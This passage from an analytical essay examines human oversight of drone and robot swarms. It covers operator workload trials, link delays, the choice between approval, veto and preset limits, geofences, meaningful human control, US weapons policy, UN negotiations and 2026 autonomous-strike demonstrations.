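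The second team's system is the source of the figure of 174 vehicles that Barca cites. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots. They divided the work among several people:

| Role | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Set the objectives and changed the mission plan |
| Swarm operator | Turned the plan into orders for groups of robots and reported what they found |
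| Health engineer | Monitored the network and individual robots, and diagnosed faults |
| Field operations officer | Managed launches, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support staff (8 or 9 people) | Moved, prepared and recovered the robots |

An engineer from the company that supplied the radios also assisted, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about one for every 13. The researchers expect to need fewer field staff as the technology matures. Someone who changes batteries should not count as a supervisor, but the health engineer did part of the job that writers on swarms assign to the operator. Taranta and colleagues say they chose these roles partly because each was about as much as one person could handle.

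These exercises show that one person can direct more than 100 vehicles, but they provide much less evidence that one person can notice what has gone wrong with the vehicles. Adams and colleagues measured workload, but not what share of errors the commanders caught or how long they took to catch them.

Overload was rare overall, but it often came when something had gone wrong. On the day with 103 vehicles, the highest workload estimate came as the commander tried to find out why some drones were stuck over the launch area, and whether others were returning because they had finished or because the simulated enemy had disabled them. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. The longest of the whole exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day during persistent network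 and software problems. The average of 3.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much attention an operator has to spare in an emergency.

Pressure from onlookers added to the commander's workload. Distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the 103-vehicle shift, and 16 percent of the workload estimates then indicated overload, compared with 5 percent afterwards. Commanders normally gave blocked vehicles time to free themselves, but with visitors watching, this commander ordered them to move sooner, which created extra work.

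### Late information and lost links

Even an attentive, sceptical and unhurried operator can also be looking at old information. During one of the Fort Campbell shifts, position reports fell at least half a minute behind. A commander later said, "We were flying blind." Taranta and colleagues describe the site as about 305 metres across, so a drone flying at 10 metres per second could cross nearly all of it in half a minute.

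Another shift shows how a lost link can affect all of the operator's tasks at once. The wind was gusting to 28 miles per hour (45 km/h), stronger than the team had ever flown in. The commander launched the mission at 13:31, and drones of one older model began falling out of the sky almost immediately. People quickly noticed the problem, and colleagues asked for the drones to be brought back. But the commander's display was not receiving position reports, and the commander could not issue new orders until it did. The commander restored the connection and began ordering the drones home at 13:37.

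Delay counts twice, once when information travels to the operator and again when the order travels back:

total delay = age of the information + time to notice and decide + time for the order to arrive

Suppose a rescue helicopter will reach a drone swarm's airspace in 50 seconds. With a live map and an instant link, an operator who takes 15 seconds to react leaves the drones 35 seconds to get out of the way. If the map is 30 seconds old and the order takes 10 seconds to arrive, the drones receive it after 55 seconds, when the helicopter is already there. A faster operator would help only a little, since the map and the link account for 40 of the 55 seconds.

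Terrain and buildings can cut a link without any enemy involvement. The first team's robots needed a clear line of sight to a mobile-phone mast and lost contact indoors. The second team began with ordinary Wi-Fi, but concrete buildings left large areas without a signal, so it switched to a network in which robots pass on each other's messages. An order can then reach a robot behind a building, as long as enough other robots are in the right places to relay it.

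A jammer could deliberately cut such links during an attack, when an operator is most likely to need them. The search then stalls if the operator was in the loop, or continues unsupervised if the operator was on the loop. The map may still show the last positions it received, so the operator may not realise the link has gone unless the map also shows how old those positions are.

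## Designing human oversight of a swarm

One way to design oversight is to give each job to people or machines, whichever does it better, as readers of Fitts's list have often tried to do. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods object that when a machine takes over a task, the person's remaining work changes, and new tasks appear that require new skills.

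Suppose engineers let software watch thirty thermal cameras over a valley, because people tire, and leave the operator to identify what it finds. The operator now sees a list of flagged shapes instead of video. Identifying a target now means deciding whether to believe a flag, which takes some knowledge of when the software tends to be wrong. The operator also has to consider whether the software has missed something on cameras where it has flagged nothing for an hour. Testing how well people spot a hiker in a photograph doesn't measure either of these skills.

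Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and machines will work together, instead of how to divide the work between them. Their question exposes a weakness in the argument for a human failsafe, which rests on the assumption that target identification is the same job whoever does it. But the question is less help to an engineer who must decide who approves a drone's descent. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2014), partly because it is simple and applies widely. The list can at least rule out some jobs, such as one person giving a swarm 225 orders in five minutes. To learn what the operator's remaining job is like, engineers have to test the whole system with real operators, including when the software fails.

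### Changing the division of work during a mission

The best division of work may change within an hour. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe three ways to change it, which differ in who decides.

With *adaptable* autonomy, the operator decides what to delegate to the drones. An operator who is busy talking to the helicopter crew can let the drones choose their own search areas for ten minutes, then take that job back. But making this decision adds to the operator's work, and it tends to come up when they already have too much to do.

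With *adaptive* autonomy, the software decides how much to do itself, based on its estimate of how the mission and the operator are doing. This spares the operator the decision but lets the software set its own level of authority. The estimate may also be poor, because questionnaires interrupt the mission and the software has to rely on signs such as heart rate instead. Suppose operators are overloaded 3 percent of the time, roughly the share estimated at Fort Campbell, and a detector catches 90 percent of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. Only about 22 percent of its alarms are then correct, and the rest lead the software to take work away from an operator who was coping.

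*Mixed-initiative* autonomy combines the two. In one version that Hussein and Abbass describe, the software makes the change when time is very short and the operator makes it otherwise. They say it is still unclear how to combine the operator's preferences with the software's recommendations, and how each change will later affect the operator's state of mind. People can also lose track of who is in control, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18. An operator whose swarm changes modes several times an hour has many chances to make a similar mistake.

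Hussein and Abbass also distinguish what a swarm is able to do from how much freedom people give it. Too much freedom leads people to rely on abilities the swarm lacks, while too little leaves some of its abilities unused. By this reasoning, the division of work should depend on the swarm's abilities as well as the operator's workload. If the drones' detectors cannot find people in low light, the operator should take back some decisions at dusk, even if that makes the evening busier. Operators may not want to do this. In an experiment Hussein and Abbass cite, people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates, although they knew less about what the team was doing when the robots had more autonomy.

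### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, adopt a scheme by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux that divides on-the-loop oversight into three kinds. The operator may supervise the system in real time, review its work afterwards to change what it does next, or set constraints before it starts. Reviewing afterwards cannot stop the action under review, so three safeguards remain when in-the-loop approval is included. The operator can set limits before the mission, approve an action just before it happens, or veto it while it is happening.

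They differ most when the operator is silent. Suppose a ridge cuts the operator's link to all thirty drones in the valley for 12 minutes, but the drones can still communicate with each other. They find ten warm shapes in that time. One is the hiker and the others are deer and sun-warmed rocks. Each drone carries a radio that it can drop.

If the drones need *approval*, each one that finds something hovers and waits. By the time the link returns, ten of the thirty have stopped searching, and the swarm has lost 54 of its 360 drone-minutes, or 15 percent. If each of the ten shapes is equally likely to be the hiker, the hiker has waited an average of 5.4 minutes since being spotted. The operator then receives ten questions at once and, at 15 seconds each, takes more than two minutes to reach the last.

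If the operator has a *veto*, each drone reports what it has found, waits 20 seconds for an objection and descends if it receives none. The hiker gets a radio almost immediately, but the drones also deliver nine radios to places where they mistook deer and rocks for a person. If the rescue helicopter changes its route in the meantime, nobody can call the drones back up.

With *limits set beforehand*, the operator tells the drones before launch that they may drop up to three radios without confirmation, must keep out of the helicopter's corridor and must land by dusk. They drop radios at the first three shapes, record the rest and continue searching. The hiker has a 30 percent chance of getting a radio during the outage. The helicopter is safe from the drones as long as it stays in the corridor the operator knew about that morning.

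| Arrangement | What silence means | Radios dropped in 12 minutes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No | 0 | The search slows down and the hiker waits |
| Veto | Yes | 10 | Nobody can stop a mistaken descent |
| Prior limits | Yes, within the limits | 3 | The limits are out of date |

A veto is dangerous here because the drones proceed both when the operator agrees and when the operator cannot reach them. Engineers can separate the two cases by having the operator's console send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat. A drone then proceeds without a veto only while it keeps receiving the heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, the drone must get the operator's approval or stay within limits set in advance. The heartbeat shows that the console is working, but not that the operator is paying attention. Some trains check for this by stopping unless the driver regularly presses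 a pedal or button. A drone operator could be required to do the same, although people can learn to press a button without thinking about it.

Whether silence should mean yes depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the action is right, *G* the benefit if it is and *L* the harm if it is not. Going ahead without an answer is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

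If reaching the hiker early is worth 20 times as much as a wasted radio, the drones should go ahead whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent, so being right about one shape in ten is good enough. If a mistaken weapon release does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chance of being right has to exceed 50/51, or about 98 percent. Few detectors are reliable enough to support that figure in conditions that differ from their training. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject this calculation because they believe that no probability entitles a machine to kill a person by default.

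A rescue team might sensibly combine the three arrangements, using prior limits for where the drones fly, a veto with a heartbeat for dropping radios, and approval for anything that sends a drone close to a person's head.

### Automatic safeguards

Prior limits protect people during an outage only if each drone can enforce them itself. The most common is an area limit, or *geofence*. The drone compares its estimated position with a stored boundary many times a minute and turns back before it reaches the line. How far before depends on its speed:

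margin = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

Here *v* is the drone's speed, *t* the delay before it reacts, *a* its deceleration when braking and *e* its position error. A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a half-second delay, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, needs 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs 95 metres.

The boundary is only as accurate as the drone's position estimate. If the estimate is off by 100 metres, the fence is too. Under the INERIS test, a fence that relies on the navigation system is not independent of a navigation fault, and a separate receiver with its own power supply would be a better safeguard.

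A time limit needs only a working clock. It restricts how long an unsupervised swarm can keep making a mistake, but it cannot prevent the mistake.

Many drones also return home by themselves. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, describe autopilots that do this when the battery falls below a set level or the drone loses its signal. A fixed battery level can be too low, so the level should depend on the distance home and the wind. Suppose a drone with a 30-minute battery turns back at 20 percent, with six minutes of flight left. If it is 3 kilometres away and flies at 10 metres per second, it gets home in five minutes. Against a wind of 5 metres per second, the trip takes ten minutes, and the drone comes down 1.2 kilometres short. The system Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe can instead send the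 drone to the nearest prepared landing pad.

Safeguards can conflict. If the straight line home crosses the helicopter's corridor, a drone with a low battery must either break its area limit or fly around it and risk running out of power. Somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. In this rescue it should be the area limit, because the helicopter's crew matters more than the drone.

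The operator also needs a single order that stops every drone. It should go to the whole swarm unless the operator deliberately narrows it, so that it doesn't fail as the Melbourne pilot's first order did, when it reached none of the drones. If the drones relay messages, the order may also have to pass through several of them. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, an order that needs five steps arrives 77 percent of the time. Sending it three times at each step raises that to more than 99.9 percent, if the losses are independent. Losses from jamming are not independent, so the drones still need a rule for what to do when they receive no signal.

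### Tests of alerts, explanations and plan checking

These safeguards cover dangers that designers foresaw. For unforeseen dangers, researchers have tried to make operators better at noticing and judging problems, with modest results so far.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested alerts on the students who supervised simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions. In one session, they played chimes through the students' headphones, more often at some times than at others. They hoped to encourage the students to switch quickly between the screen and other things, as the runner-up in the earlier experiment had done. Scores were slightly lower with the alerts, but the difference was not significant. Some students were confused by chimes meant to draw their attention to a screen they were already watching.

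The researchers saw some promise in the results of the most distracted of the nine students, who watched more when the chimes were more frequent. This student scored above the group's average with the alerts and below it without them. But the student's own score was lower in the session with alerts, which was also the student's first. Only this student showed a statistically significant link between chimes and attention. If alerts had no effect on anyone, nine independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one significant result about 37 percent of the time.

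The chimes also carried no information, because the researchers had fixed their timing in advance. An alert that sounds when a third of the swarm has gathered in one place would give the operator a reason to look. Such alerts would work only for patterns that somebody had thought to program.

Another remedy is for the drones' software to explain what it is doing. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of searches, each lasting about 90 seconds, to 78 people recruited online and seven people with drone experience. In some, a drone reacted to something that was not there, such as an object it had mistaken for a person. When two drones reacted to different events at the same time, 64 percent of the online participants understood both with a short explanation next to each drone, compared with 48 percent with a detailed one. Each online participant watched only one of five recordings, so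 probably about 16 people saw each one. The gap is therefore only two or three people, but it fits the participants' most common complaint, that things happened too fast.

The participants did much worse when the software was wrong. They answered 62.5 percent of questions about the situation correctly when a single drone reacted properly to mist, but 23 percent when one followed a person who did not exist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed that person was real. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot quite show this, because every recording included an explanation of some kind. In the closest comparison, between the two recordings in which one of two reports was false, participants answered 39.5 percent of questions correctly with short explanations and 32 percent with detailed ones.

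To avoid overloading the operator, the interface gave a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low. This design calls for caution because it draws attention to doubtful cases and away from mistakes the software makes with high confidence, which the operator most needs to catch. Direct requests for intervention worked better. When a drone could not return home and its display showed a request for manual control, all but one of the experienced participants noticed and said they would have taken over.

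A computer can also check orders and plans before the robots carry them out. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, present a system in which an operator can add missions, cancel them, change their priority and move robots between them while a fleet is working. It represents missions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In the valley, a rule might be

¬*r* U *c*

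which means "no radio drop (*r*) until a second drone has confirmed the shape (*c*)". The planner looks for ways to share out the tasks that satisfy every such rule and do not need more robots than the fleet has.

In a three-minute simulation with 80 robots, HECTOR revised its plan 12 times, taking an average of 0.36 seconds and at most 0.87 seconds each time. An operator who has to wait a minute for each new plan will stop asking for them. During the simulation, the operator raised the priority of one task but also assigned elsewhere ten robots that the task needed. The system showed that the fleet could not do both, and the operator chose to prioritize the task.

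This check can find orders that contradict each other, but not mistaken orders that are consistent. If the operator sends half the drones to the hut while the hiker lies by the stream, the plan breaks no rules and passes. Wang and colleagues did not recruit participants to test whether people catch bad plans, so the simulation shows only that the software can keep up with an operator's changes. Replanning also doesn't interrupt tasks already under way, which avoids disruption, but an operator would need a separate stop order to halt them.

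### Central command or shared control

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center argue that dangerous missions need central command. In their design, a central node collects information from every vehicle, decides for all of them and sends out orders. It can make the best use of the whole fleet, change every vehicle's plan at once and explain its decisions, because it has all the information. The operator deals with one system instead of thirty, and it is clearer who is responsible.

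They argue plausibly that it is virtually impossible for a person to be in the loop of a swarm in the strict sense, where behaviour emerges from local rules. Real-time supervision does not suit such a swarm either, so people can only set limits beforehand and review afterwards. If this is right, a rescue team that wants a veto over each descent has to accept some centralisation.

Their abstract goes further and claims that central command with backups beats the alternatives "across all metrics". Their own ratings do not support this:

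| Quality | Decentralised | Hybrid | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | Low | Medium | High |
| Ease of human involvement | Low | Low | High |
| Ability to adapt | Low | High | High |
| Efficient use of the fleet | Medium | High | High |
| Coping with failed parts | High | High | Medium |
| Reliable communication | High | High | Medium |

The two "medium" ratings for central command are for a system with backup nodes and a network in which vehicles relay messages. The ratings are judgements drawn from other studies, not measurements. Central command is clearly more predictable and easier for a person to take part in, but it copes less well when parts fail or links break.

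Crandall and colleagues prefer shared control because they worry more about a mistaken operator. Redundancy does not protect against operator mistakes, since a backup computer will pass on the same wrong order. But Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rightly stress that, under shared control, an operator who cannot predict how the swarm will weigh an instruction will find it hard to know whether to give it.

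The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend guarding against failures by letting vehicles decide for themselves within broad orders, which is a step towards the hybrid design. A swarm can also combine central authority over safety orders with shared control over where to search. None of the experiments described here compares the two designs with the same operators and failures.

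### Meaningful human control

A rescue team can choose among these designs by counting the missions each one saves and loses. With weapons, many people also want to know whether humans still control the use of force and can be held responsible for it. They call this *meaningful human control*, and Barca lists achieving it over swarms as a significant unsolved challenge.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility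 for it. They adapted both conditions from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The drones that gather over resting deer fail the tracking condition because they respond to warmth, while the team sent them to find a person. Better detection software would improve tracking without the operator doing anything. The Melbourne show illustrates a weakness in tracing. The pilot had the authority to stop the fleet but did not know that the software displayed the wind speed. Someone at the manufacturer who had no part in the decision to fly may have understood the system better.

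On this account, putting a person at a console is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A person can be in the loop and still approve 80 percent of a machine's false alarms. A swarm with well-chosen limits, designed and launched by people who understand it, could meet both conditions for control with nobody watching it.

That flexibility is also the account's main difficulty. A commander may want speed, a lawyer may want caution and a designer may want reliability, so somebody has to decide whose reasons the system should track. There is also no agreed scale for measuring how well it tracks them.

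Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre give a more practical version in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). It has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

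An inspector could check most of this. The second component is probably the hardest for a swarm to satisfy, because an operator whose map is half a minute old may have enough information when the drones set off but too little when they arrive. If children walk into a courtyard in the meantime, as they did in Kabul without the strike team noticing, a decision that was informed two minutes earlier is no longer informed.

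The two accounts differ on whether an operator must decide anything. Horowitz and Scharre require a conscious human decision to use the weapon, though not necessarily a separate one for each target. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the work of designers and planners alone could in principle be enough for human control.

### The US directive and the UN talks

US policy avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions and defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does.

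Some of these conditions resemble the prior limits for the search drones. Tests must show that the weapon will complete engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The exemptions from this review matter for swarms. One covers systems in which the operator selects the targets. If such a system is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses its link to the operator, the directive does not allow it to select new targets by itself. Another exemption covers supervised defences against fast or massed attacks on crewed bases and vehicles. A person can stop these defences, but the experience of the Patriot crews suggests that a minute may be too little time for that to help.

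The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, so the human judgement it requires can vary with the weapon and the situation. Defenders of the directive consider this realistic because a missile that intercepts other missiles needs less human attention than one that searches for vehicles. Critics answer that such a loose standard can allow almost any amount of autonomy.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of experts received a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a result. Its drafts have used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate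 human judgement and control".

Many states want a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot use in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes advance limits on the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants a person to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time, whereas the US directive can accept limits without such supervision.

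Russia argues that existing law is enough, and the United States has resisted a binding treaty. China has supported a ban but defines its scope narrowly. In December 2025, more than 160 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its draft with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

### Two demonstrations in 2026

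Two companies' demonstrations put the human decision at quite different points. Auterion, a drone software company, showed its system to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson on a farm in Maryland. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Manson's article, an operator viewed an old tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five points on it, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. The drones would have followed the tank if it had moved.

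Auterion tested a drone swarm with live warheads on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida, according to Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. One operator directed three drones against three targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* relays the company's account that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes.

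In both tests a person chose particular objects, so the system is close to the directive's category of weapons whose targets an operator selects. The operator can use information that the drones lack, such as the fact that a unit has just captured the tank. But in Maryland a single press committed five drones, so one mistake would have misdirected all five. The operator also judged the target through one drone's camera, although a swarm can look from several angles at once. At 20 metres per second, the last 200 metres would take ten seconds, leaving little time to notice that somebody has climbed onto the tank.

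In Sweden, people made their decisions earlier and in more general terms. A small drone flew over a snowy test range in January 2026, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report, explains that people had defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the start button. The headline of the TechRadar report, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn.

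This was a single drone, but Scaleout, the Swedish company behind the software, describes the next step in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) as drones that share what they have seen and divide up search areas. Its system ranks targets by criteria that people set for the mission, and can switch targets without asking anyone if a more important one appears.

By the US definition, this would be an autonomous weapon. The people who drew the map and set the criteria had to judge in advance that anything of a certain type, within a certain area, would be a proper target. That judgement is easier to defend for an armoured engineering vehicle on an empty test range than for a white Toyota in a city. It also depends on the map staying accurate. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators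 believe Russia has already let AI choose final targets in populated places. The investigators point to a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

The Swedish drone had a pilot on standby and a working link throughout the exercise, and the pilot did not intervene. In effect, the test combined limits set beforehand with a pilot's veto. Scaleout built the software for places without a working link, where the map and the criteria would be the only human control left.
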